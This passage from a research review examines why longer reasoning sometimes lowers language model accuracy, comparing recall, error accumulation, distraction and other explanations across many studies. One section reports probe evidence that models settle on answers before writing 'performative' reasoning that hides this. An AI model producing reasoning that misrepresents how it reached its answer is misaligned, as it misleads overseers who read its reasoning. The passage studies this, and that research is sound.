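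These results support the claim that models recall familiar solutions, but they count against the claim that written reasoning disrupts recall. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 reason at length before answering, yet they often kept using a familiar solution that no longer worked. If reasoning easily disrupted recall, it should have helped on these problems.

Yan and colleagues also ran two models with thinking on and off:

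| Model | Originals, thinking off | Originals, thinking on | Altered, thinking off | Altered, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 80.0% | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7% | 81.9% | 21.4% | 23.8% |

Thinking raised Claude's and Gemini's scores on the original, familiar problems, where the recall hypothesis predicts a drop, and made little difference on the altered ones. Claude's gain on the originals was only about four problems out of 158, which could be chance. But both models also gained on the originals in a separate set of 57 image problems, Claude by 7.4 points and Gemini by 4.9. The runs with thinking off may still have included some visible reasoning.

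Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report a much larger advantage for thinking on altered puzzles. Of the 149 altered puzzles, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. But these are two different models, so thinking may not account for the whole gap.

### Answers that are ready before the reasoning

A model that has retrieved an answer should have it before it writes any reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. They applied the probes at each point in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also forced the models to answer early, and had another language model read the reasoning so far and identify the answer, if any, that the reasoning had reached.

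They used a corrected version of MMLU, whose questions mostly require knowledge, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the probes and the forced answers agreed well with the models' final answers from the beginning, long before the language model reading the text could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it had not. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe and the text reader gained accuracy as the reasoning went on. A value of zero means both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with values of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

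In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident in the same answer from start to finish. One of these traces was for a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence hardly changed.

This supports the claim that many easy questions need no written steps. It does not show that the model retrieved the answers, because a quick internal computation would also make an answer available early. An early answer may also be wrong, since the probes predict whatever answer the model will eventually choose.

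The 215 traces also show that a model can write at length without changing an answer it already has. We can't use them to estimate how often reasoning does change the answer, because Boppana and colleagues selected traces in which confidence stayed high.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, argue that a successful probe may be detecting the answer a model is about to write rather than one it has decided on. They tested this with DecisionDepth, an artificial puzzle in which the model must choose among several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

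This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a probe's output as a decision, but it does not refute the MMLU result. DecisionDepth seems to need written steps. Llama 3.1 8B, the other model Han and colleagues used, scored no better than chance on DecisionDepth when answering directly, so there may have been no early answer for a probe to find.

Han and colleagues got the reverse result on MMLU with Qwen3-8B and the same kind of probe as Boppana and colleagues. The probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 62.8 points, compared with 23.0 for the probe that predicted the next option the model would mention. The final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points even before the model had mentioned any option.

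They did not find early answers in an older model with 7 billion parameters, but the probe they used there covered only 64 tokens at a time. Boppana and colleagues had also found that smaller models reach their answers later. The objection does not apply to the forced answers in *Reasoning Theater*, because the model actually gives them.

### Facts that a model recalls only after thinking

If recall needs no written steps, thinking should make little difference on simple factual questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that it often helps. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, testing each fact in several ways with eight attempts per question.

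They count a fact as "encoded" if the model can supply it without thinking when given the passage that leads up to it. They count it as "known" if the model can also answer four separate questions about it, two of which ask in the opposite direction. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To pass any of these tests, the model has to be right more than half the time.

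GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, compared with at most 20% of those it had not encoded. Each question concerns a single fact and requires no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored.

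So a model sometimes needs to write out steps to retrieve a stored answer. The benefit was larger for obscure facts. With Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for those from the most-visited fifth. The gain on popular facts is contrary to the recall hypothesis, which would lead one to expect a loss.

However, the categories in this study can hide cases where thinking harms recall. If a model gets a fact right without thinking but wrong after thinking, the fact still counts as directly recalled. Thinking could therefore help with many facts and disturb the recall of a few others.

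### Looking for the disturbance

To show that writing out reasoning disturbs recall, an experiment would need to find stored solutions that a model gives when it answers directly but not when it writes out its reasoning first. It would also need to find more of these failures than normal variation between two attempts would produce.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. They tested five sizes of Qwen3 on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, with thinking on and off, and compared the answers question by question. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

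| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Share of right direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.4% | 12.3% | 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 5.8% | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| 8 billion | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% |
| 14 billion | 6.8% | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| 32 billion | 6.3% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

At every size, thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled, but it still changed a noticeable number of correct answers to wrong ones. In one example, the model correctly said without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

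Some of these reversals would occur even if thinking had no effect. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model, in either mode, has a 50% chance of answering correctly on 30% of the questions and always gives the same result on the rest. A quarter of the uncertain questions would then go from right to wrong by luck. That is 7.5% of all questions, which matches the measured figure. The researchers do not report how often two answers in the same mode disagree, so luck could explain much of the loss.

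Even if the losses are real, they may not involve well-stored facts. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning traces behind the lost answers often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure", and they suggest that long thinking amplifies uncertainty about facts the model knows poorly. The larger models, which answered more questions correctly without thinking, lost a smaller share of those answers. This suggests that firmly stored facts are harder to disturb, whereas under the recall hypothesis the most familiar solutions should suffer.

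Thinking can also lower accuracy on problems whose answers a model is unlikely to have memorized. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as checking whether a string contains a given letter. A model can learn how to do these tasks, but it is unlikely to have memorized the answer for each string. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without thinking and 81.9% with it. The paper suggests that thinking makes the format of the answers less consistent, which would lower the score even if recall were unaffected.

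### Separating familiarity from difficulty

Most of these studies compare problems that differ in both difficulty and familiarity. The decisive test would vary the two separately, with easy and hard problems that the model has seen and equally easy and hard ones that it has not. For each group, researchers would measure the penalty

Δ = accuracy when answering directly − accuracy when reasoning first

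so that Δ is positive when reasoning hurts. If recall is the cause, the penalty should follow familiarity. If something about easy problems themselves is the cause, it should follow difficulty.

| Problems | Prediction if recall is the cause | Prediction if easiness is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, familiar | Reasoning hurts | Reasoning hurts |
| Easy, unfamiliar | No penalty | Reasoning hurts |
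| Hard, familiar | Reasoning hurts | No penalty |
| Hard, unfamiliar | No penalty | No penalty |

Both explanations predict that extra reasoning hurts performance on easy, familiar problems, so testing only those problems cannot show which explanation is right. To tell them apart, researchers could test easy problems that a model has not seen and hard problems that it has. "Hard" would have to mean hard for people or requiring many steps, because reasoning can only make the model fail hard, familiar problems if it can solve some of them directly.

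Yan and colleagues come closest to comparing familiar and unfamiliar easy problems, since they tested the same two models on familiar problems and on altered versions of them. Thinking helped more on the originals than on the altered versions, by 4.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the reverse of what the recall hypothesis predicts. But the altered problems are a poor substitute for unfamiliar ones, because they closely resemble familiar ones and so encourage a particular wrong answer, which a new problem would not.

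Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found a pattern that fits the recall hypothesis better. They steered small reasoning models by choosing the first word of the reasoning. Starting with "Okay" led to long reasoning with rechecking, while "To" led to short, direct reasoning. The longer style lowered accuracy on questions about capital cities but raised it by up to 60% on unusual sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7.

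Capital cities are more familiar than sums in base 7, but recalling a capital also takes only a single fact, while the sum takes several dependent steps. Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps mainly with calculation and symbol manipulation, which could explain the result without appealing to memory. Both conditions also included reasoning, so the experiment compares two styles of reasoning and doesn't test reasoning against direct answering.

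Planning first helped slightly on the easiest third of the less familiar contest problems that Hadhoud and colleagues collected, and hurt slightly on the hardest third. The study had no matching set of familiar problems, so it covers only one side of the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

Evidence is scarcest for problems that are hard but familiar. The 2024 AIME problems may be an example for Qwen3, which came out in 2025 and could easily have been trained on them. Qwen3-8B did far better on them with thinking than in its "no-think" mode, so if its training data included the solutions, thinking did not stop it from using them. But nobody outside Alibaba can check the training data, and a model can't necessarily recall the solution to a problem it was trained on.

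None of these studies uses the whole design, and their results cannot be combined directly because they use different models and different kinds of extra reasoning. Olmo 3 would be a good model for a proper test because researchers can check its training data. Researchers could also make problems familiar to a model by adapting the split-half method that Spiesberger and colleagues used. They would write new easy and hard problems, fine-tune the model on direct answers to a random half of each, and then test both halves with and without reasoning. If reasoning hurt performance more on the half the model had trained on, that would be direct evidence that reasoning disturbs recall. Equal harm on both halves of the easy problems would mean that the harm has another cause.

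## Other explanations for the loss of accuracy

Extra reasoning could lower accuracy even on problems the model has never seen. A longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to make a mistake, doubt a correct answer or follow an irrelevant detail, and some tasks are hard to put into words. Some of these explanations predict the largest losses on easy problems, as the recall hypothesis does. Others predict losses on long problems, or only on questions with misleading wording.

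### Errors that add up

Suppose each step has a 2% chance of being wrong and one wrong step ruins the answer. Spreading a one-step problem over 20 steps would then lower accuracy from 98% to about 67%. Splitting a hard problem into more steps also has a benefit, because each step is simpler and so less likely to go wrong.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turned this trade-off into a formula. If a sum has T additions and the model works it out in N steps, its accuracy is

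A(N) = α [(1 − E)(1 − σ)]^N

Here σ is the chance that the model sets up a step wrongly, E is the chance that it gets a correctly set-up step wrong, and α is a constant. In the simplest version σ = T/C, where C is the largest problem size the model was trained to handle, and E = T/(NM), where M is the number of additions it can manage in one step. Adding steps lowers E but gives the model more chances to fail. Accuracy peaks at

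N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)), with Z = W₋₁(−(1 − T/C)/e)

where W₋₁ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which solves equations of the form we^w = x. N* rises with T and falls with M, so harder problems need more steps and stronger models need fewer.

As an example, we set σ at 2% and α at 1, and compare an easy problem with a hard one. In one correctly set-up step, the model would get the easy problem wrong 5% of the time and the hard one wrong 90% of the time.

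| Problem | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Hard | 10% | 34% | 27% |

Every extra step lowers accuracy on the easy problem, while accuracy on the hard one is highest with about five steps. The simple version gives pessimistic estimates for hard problems. Even if the model set up every step correctly, splitting the hard problem into steps could not raise accuracy above 41%. Wu and colleagues show that an optimal length also exists under more general assumptions about error.

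Their best evidence comes from small GPT-2 networks that they trained to add long series of numbers. They controlled how many additions the network handled per step, so they could vary the length of the solution without changing the problem. Accuracy rose with the number of steps and then fell. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for networks with more layers.

They also sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard competition problems from Qwen2.5 chat models. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to four for the 72-billion-parameter model. This result is less reliable, because they picked the best length after seeing the scores and there were few solutions at each length.

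A model may also write a longer solution because it has made a mistake or become unsure. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several solutions to the same question and found that the longest were 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than randomly chosen ones. Using the same question rules out difficulty as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the extra length caused the errors or resulted from them.

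Other theories also predict that the best reasoning length changes with problem difficulty or model ability. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B converged to longer chains for harder mathematics, and that stronger models converged to shorter ones. It attributes this to a balance between underfitting and overfitting. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an optimal length from another theory and argues that the explanation by Wu and colleagues relies on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. A change in the best length is therefore not enough to show that accumulated error is the cause.

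The formula also has no separate term for correcting mistakes, which reasoning models often do. The small model that Zhou, Rong and Lin tested usually recovered even after they inserted a false claim into its reasoning. The formula doesn't fit repeated checking well either. QwQ's thirteen solutions to 2 + 3 were separate attempts, so a mistake in the ninth would not necessarily have affected the answer from the first. Accumulated error is a better explanation for a chat model that works through a problem once.

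### Errors that grow with length

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that steps become less reliable as a chain gets longer. They blame attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text. As the text grows, attention spreads more thinly and the model loses track of where it is in the problem. They write the chance of an error at step d as

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

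where ε₀ is the starting error rate, γ is the rate at which attention weakens and L is the number of steps over which it stays usable. The chance of getting m steps right in a row is then at most

exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L))

The error rate fitted to GPT-4o starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. A 20-step chain would be free of errors at most 54% of the time, compared with 67% if the rate stayed at 2%. The chance of an error-free chain drops below half after about 22 steps instead of 34.

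Guo and colleagues tested models on puzzles that involve sorting a list by swapping neighboring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. But longer puzzles are also harder, so this decline does not show that extra reasoning reduces accuracy on any given puzzle. The theory predicts no such harm on short problems, and Guo and colleagues expect reasoning to remain useful on most GSM8K word problems, which need few steps.

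They proposed two tests to compare their explanation with the one in *When More is Less*. If models fail because they write chains of the wrong length, as that paper argues, training on solutions of the right length should add at least 5 points, and a prompt to reason at greater length should add more than 10. If attention is the limit, training should add less than 3 points and the prompt less than 2. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 solutions of the right length added 0.9 points, and the prompt added about 0.8.

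These results do not settle the question, because Wu and colleagues made neither prediction. By their formula, a longer chain should even lower accuracy once it passes the optimal length. Guo and colleagues acknowledge choosing the thresholds themselves, and telling the models how many swaps a puzzle needed raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, above the 5-point threshold. The direct evidence on attention is also weak, since the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error that the theory requires.

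One of Wu and colleagues' results fits the idea that the error rate per step grows as chains get longer. On sums with 24 additions, their network was right 96% of the time when it used five steps and 68% when it used 24. That is an error rate of about 0.8% per step in the short chains and 1.6% in the long ones, even though each step in the long chains was simpler and their formula predicts that simpler steps are less prone to error. The result comes from a single small network, but it suggests that length itself can make steps less reliable.

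### Doubt about a correct answer

A model may also keep checking because the answer it has worked out does not match its first guess. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1 counting the letter r in "strawberry". The model's first guess was two, and it kept rechecking even after its reasoning had correctly found three.

Researchers estimated a model's first guess by forcing it to answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions into halves by how far these guesses were from the answer the model gave after reasoning. Reasoning traces were 21 to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap, across three models and tests of letter counting, logic and competition mathematics. The models took about as long to reach their first answer in both halves, so most of the extra length came afterwards.

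Dang and colleagues tested whether the first guess causes the checking by deleting the question as soon as a 14-billion-parameter model reached its first answer. The model wrote 31 to 54% less after that point. Its accuracy on letter counting fell by about half a percentage point, but it solved 20 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 instead of 19, and 14 on AIME 2025 instead of 11. These gains came largely from cases where the model had previously got stuck repeating the same text, and with so few problems they could be due to chance. The letter-counting result shows no sign that rechecking hurt accuracy on those easy questions.

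Another experiment changed the guess itself. For each counting question in a set, the researchers trained the model on 50 sentences that stated an answer, either right or wrong, and then asked it the question. In the control condition, the sentences were about other questions.

| Answer taught | Mean length, control | Mean length, taught | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
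| Wrong | 356 tokens | 455 tokens | 89.5% | 83.4% |
| Right | 601 tokens | 412 tokens | 67.0% | 76.6% |

Teaching the model a wrong answer made its reasoning longer and less accurate. This is good evidence that a bad first guess can lower accuracy as well as waste tokens, though the experiment covers only one model and one kind of question.

Dang and colleagues found that teaching the model the right answer made its reasoning shorter and more accurate. This bears on the recall hypothesis because it shows that a stored answer can support reasoning. They do not report how reasoning compared with direct answering after this training, so reasoning might still have scored lower.

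If doubt is the cause, the model is at risk on problems where its first guess is wrong. Problems that it reliably gets right without reasoning should be fairly safe, contrary to the claim about easy problems. But some problems that are easy for people, such as counting letters, would be risky. DeepSeek-R1's most common answer without reasoning was right on only 55.8% of the counting questions, though it scored 99.2% with reasoning.

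### Distracting details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote trivial questions and added irrelevant material to them. In a typical one, you are told that you have an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits you have, and the answer is always two. Up to five distractors appear between the statement and the question. They are either mathematical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code.

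The researchers asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% on questions with mathematical distractors and to about 80% on those with code distractors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was stable with the mathematical distractors and improved with the code. In the reasoning traces, a model often considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them, which may explain how longer reasoning does harm.

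Gema and colleagues also sampled five responses per question without telling the models how much to write, and ranked them by length. On questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. Its accuracy did not fall this way when they asked it to reason more, so the longest responses may have been long because the model was already distracted. On logic-grid puzzles, o3-mini did better when asked to reason more, but when it was not told how much to write, its longer responses were less accurate than its shorter ones.

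The harm also depends on the distractors, since irrelevant detail is not always enough to cause it. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, the elementary school problems in ASDiv, and GSM-IC, which adds an irrelevant sentence to each word problem.

Memory may contribute to some of these errors. When the researchers worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes, o3 became more accurate as they added distractors. They suggest that o3 took the familiar wording as a sign of a hard problem, and that the distractors made the paradox harder to recognize. If so, o3 failed because it recalled the wrong thing, as with the altered puzzles in RoR-Bench, and not because it lost a correct memory.

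### A wider spread of answers

Longer reasoning could also make a model's answers more varied. This would hurt when its usual answer is right and might help when it is wrong. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, illustrate this by treating answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve, and the reward for an answer falls off in a bell curve around the correct one. The expected reward is

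R = 1/√(2πS) · exp(−D²/(2S))

where D is the distance between the centers of the two curves and S is the sum of their variances. Extra reasoning is assumed to increase S. A little calculus shows that R is highest when S = D². If the model's answers already center on the correct one, D is zero and any widening lowers the reward. If they center far from it, widening helps until S reaches D², then hurts.

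This matches the claim about easy and hard problems without assuming anything about memory. It is also similar to the explanation based on variety for the 2023 brainstorming results. But the formula is only an analogy, because real answers rarely lie on a line and a nearly right answer usually gets no credit.

Ghosal and colleagues tested three small reasoning models, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They also sampled several answers from the smallest model after each "Wait". The answers became more varied as reasoning grew, and the variation rose steeply once reasoning got very long.

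They conclude that the early gains are an illusion produced by more varied answers instead of better reasoning. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found evidence against this by separating the spread of a model's answers from their center. They trained three small models with different length penalties to get versions that wrote different amounts. They then sampled many answers to each problem and recorded the average accuracy and how often the most common answer was right.

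Average accuracy often peaked at a medium output length. On AIME 2024, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that averaged about 6,600 tokens scored 24.7%, while one that averaged more than 12,000 scored 19.5%. But as long outputs got even longer and average accuracy leveled off or fell, the most common answer was right on more problems, while the other answers varied more.

Suppose four of ten answers to a problem are correct and the other six are all different. A single answer is right 40% of the time, but the most common answer is correct, so a majority-style vote would select it. Longer reasoning can therefore improve a model's most common answer while making any single answer less reliable. Each reasoning length in this study comes from a separately trained version of the model, so differences in training could contribute, but the pattern held across several models and in both mathematics and code.

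The spread explanation does not specify why the answers vary. Accumulated error may be one cause, since random slips that build up over a long chain of reasoning would make them vary.

### Tasks that are hard to put into words

People sometimes do worse when they have to explain their thinking, for example when recognizing a face they have just described. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks of this kind from psychology and gave them to models with and without chain of thought. These are the results for GPT-4o:

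| Task | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string fits an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognizing a face | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions (rounds needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging when water in a tilted glass reaches the rim | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | 61% | 63% |

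The figure for logical inconsistency is for the largest of three sets of sentences, and the one for apartments averages three levels of difficulty.

In the grammar task, the model is given 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and classifies a new string by whether it follows the same rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a subset of these questions, 36.3 points below GPT-4o's direct answers. The gap is between two different models, but GPT-4o also scored only 62.5% with chain of thought in a related test. Chain of thought lowered the scores of six of the other seven models by 1.8 to 8.8 points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 1.8.

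This is some of the best evidence that reasoning can lower accuracy without disrupting the recall of a memorized solution. The researchers generated 100 grammars at random, so GPT-4o is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The task was easy for GPT-4o in the sense that it was right 87.5% of the time without reasoning. The recall hypothesis predicts no loss of accuracy on easy, unfamiliar problems, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when it reasoned.

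The labeling task shows how reasoning can lead a model to the wrong approach. The model had to learn which of two labels went with each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, while the license plate identified each vehicle exactly. With direct answering, GPT-4o soon learned all ten. With chain of thought, it leveled off at about eight, the score it would get by relying on that one feature. After a strong hint to match license plates, it did as well with chain of thought as with direct answering. The model could therefore reason its way to the right method but did not do so by default, which resembles lock-in to a flawed plan.

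Models did not share the human weakness on the other three tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that models, unlike the people in the original study, have seen a lot of formal logic in training, and that they can look back at every detail about an apartment instead of remembering it. People judge the tilting glass better when they imagine the movement, but models probably can't imagine it, so reasoning in words has no such ability to interfere with. These explanations came partly from comparing the abilities of people and models beforehand, but the experiments do not test them directly.

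Chain of thought can also hurt instruction following. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with simple requirements such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. Chain of thought lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models, and Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. Models often focused on the content and missed a simple requirement, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. Reasoning helped with some requirements, such as producing a valid file format or using a rare letter exactly six times.

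The researchers also measured the models' attention to the requirements while they wrote their answers, and found that it was lower after chain of thought. This fits the idea that reasoning draws attention away from the requirements, though lower attention could accompany the errors without causing them. Models with built-in reasoning lost much less accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 90.6% with thinking off and 90.2% with it on.

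The losses did not depend much on how complicated the instructions were. Across ten of the models, chain of thought lowered accuracy by an average of 5.8 points on IFEval and 3.8 on ComplexBench, whose requirements depend on one another. Without Llama 3 8B, the average losses were 4.6 and 4.2 points.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, and some would produce nearly the same results. Accumulated error and a wider spread of answers would both make accuracy peak early on easy problems and later on hard ones, so finding this pattern does not favor one explanation over the other.

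Changing one feature of the problem or the model is more informative. Researchers can remove distracting details, teach the model a different first guess, or generate problems that it cannot have memorized. Each of these has produced a clear result, though usually with one or two models and a narrow kind of task. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one can also help distinguish the explanations. The most common answer should stay correct if reasoning only makes the answers vary more, but not if a distraction leads most of them to the same mistake.

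| Explanation | Easy problems | Hard problems | Evidence that helps to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed recall | Loss only on familiar ones | Loss only on familiar ones | GPT-4o lost 23 points on new grammars, so there must be other causes |
| Accumulated error | Loss after a few extra steps | Gain, then loss | The peak moved as predicted in controlled arithmetic, but other theories predict this too |
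| Growing error | Little or no loss | Loss when a problem needs many exact steps | Error per step doubled in longer chains in one small network; the role of attention is unproven |
| Doubt | Loss where the first guess is wrong | More checking, since first guesses are usually wrong | Teaching a model wrong answers lowered its accuracy by 6 points |
| Distraction | Loss where details mislead | Loss where details mislead | Claude Opus 4 lost 10 to 20 points with distractors; standard arithmetic tests showed no such decline |
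| Wider spread | Loss from the start if the usual answer is right | Gain, then loss | The most common answer improved while single answers became less reliable |
| Task hard to put into words | Loss on such tasks | Loss on such tasks | The loss on artificial grammars persisted when researchers made the grammars simpler |

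## Predicting which problems need reasoning

Adaptive reasoning requires recognizing in time which problems need reasoning. That decision depends on how much reasoning would help, but many methods instead try to predict how hard a problem is. Reasoning may not help at all with a very hard problem.

### Difficulty and benefit

Let p_D be the model's chance of being right when it answers directly and p_R its chance after reasoning. If a correct answer is worth V and the reasoning costs an extra C, the model should reason when

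(p_R − p_D) × V > C

If a correct answer is worth $1 and reasoning costs 5 cents, reasoning is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points.

| Problem | Direct | With reasoning | Value of the gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 98% | 1 cent | Answer directly |
| Hard but solvable | 20% | 80% | 60 cents | Reason |
| Out of reach | 1% | 2% | 1 cent | Answer directly, or decline |

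A system that reasons whenever a problem looks hard would wrongly reason on the third problem. This mistake can be expensive, because models often write the most on problems they fail. The right choice also depends on V, the value of a correct answer. If V were $10, reasoning would be worth its cost on all three problems. But if reasoning makes a correct answer less likely, so that p_R is below p_D, no value of V justifies it.

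*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the rule to choose among many computation budgets. For each question, the system picks the budget that maximizes expected accuracy minus λ times the computation used, where λ is a weight that rises when computation is scarce.

Some methods assume that the benefit of extra reasoning grows with difficulty. *CODA* (2026), which trains models to vary how much they reason, makes the "mild" assumption that at any given reasoning length, harder questions gain at least as much from further reasoning as easier ones. This assumption fails for problems beyond the model's ability. Bae (2026), in *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, notes that when answers are either right or wrong, another attempt helps most at intermediate difficulty. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability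 p and a program can check the answers, a second attempt adds p(1 − p) to the chance of solving the problem. The gain is 9 percentage points when p is 90%, 25 when it is 50%, and about 1 when it is 1%.

Measured gains fall between these two views. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that using 15 to 20 times as much computation as an ordinary chain of thought raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy tasks (from 94.4%), 8.5 on medium ones (from 53.0%) and 9.0 on hard ones (from 8.4%). Hard tasks gained the most, but the models still failed more than 80% of them, so much of the extra computation there was wasted too.

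*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an example closer to the third row of the table. People do far better than models on its 85 questions about images. Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from "none" to "xhigh" made each question nearly 100 times as expensive and increased the number of correct answers from two (2.4%) to nine (10.6%). Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. According to the paper, the models fail to extract the right evidence from the image, and longer reasoning does not fix this.

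### What the question alone reveals

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct from its internal activations before it wrote anything. They averaged the activations for trivia questions the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line through the two averages. They scored each new question by where its activations fell along this line.

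They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right scores higher than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For each of six models, they built the line from TriviaQA alone, then tested it on other kinds of questions.

| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, new questions | 0.73 to 0.83 |
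| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Single sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The method generalized well to other factual questions but barely to GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual recall and arithmetic may rely on different internal signals. But the method also worked on one-step arithmetic, so it may struggle with multi-step problems rather than with arithmetic itself. Sprague and colleagues found that chain of thought helps most on multi-step problems, so the method fails on the problems where an adaptive system most needs its predictions.

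The alternatives to using activations were no better on GSM8K. A classifier that saw only the text of the question slightly outperformed the activations on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but usually did much worse on new kinds of question. Asking the models to state their confidence mostly worked poorly, although Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence reached 0.91 on single sums.

Probes work better when they are trained on the kind of problem they will assess. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics problems and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for one small mathematics model and 0.79 for a larger one. The signal is therefore present for mathematics, but a probe trained on trivia does not detect it. Few new training examples may be needed, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 trivia questions.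 However, a system that receives unfamiliar kinds of task would still have no suitable examples.

A greater problem is that these probes predict success under one condition, while the decision rule depends on the difference in success between two conditions. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that success becomes harder to predict as the model reasons more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss at high effort, where it reached 0.76, but not at medium effort. High effort also leaves few failures to train the probes on.

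The estimated benefit also combines the errors in both predictions. If each prediction is typically off by 15 points and the errors are independent, the estimated benefit is typically off by about 21 points, far more than the 5-point threshold in the example above.

### The first few tokens of reasoning

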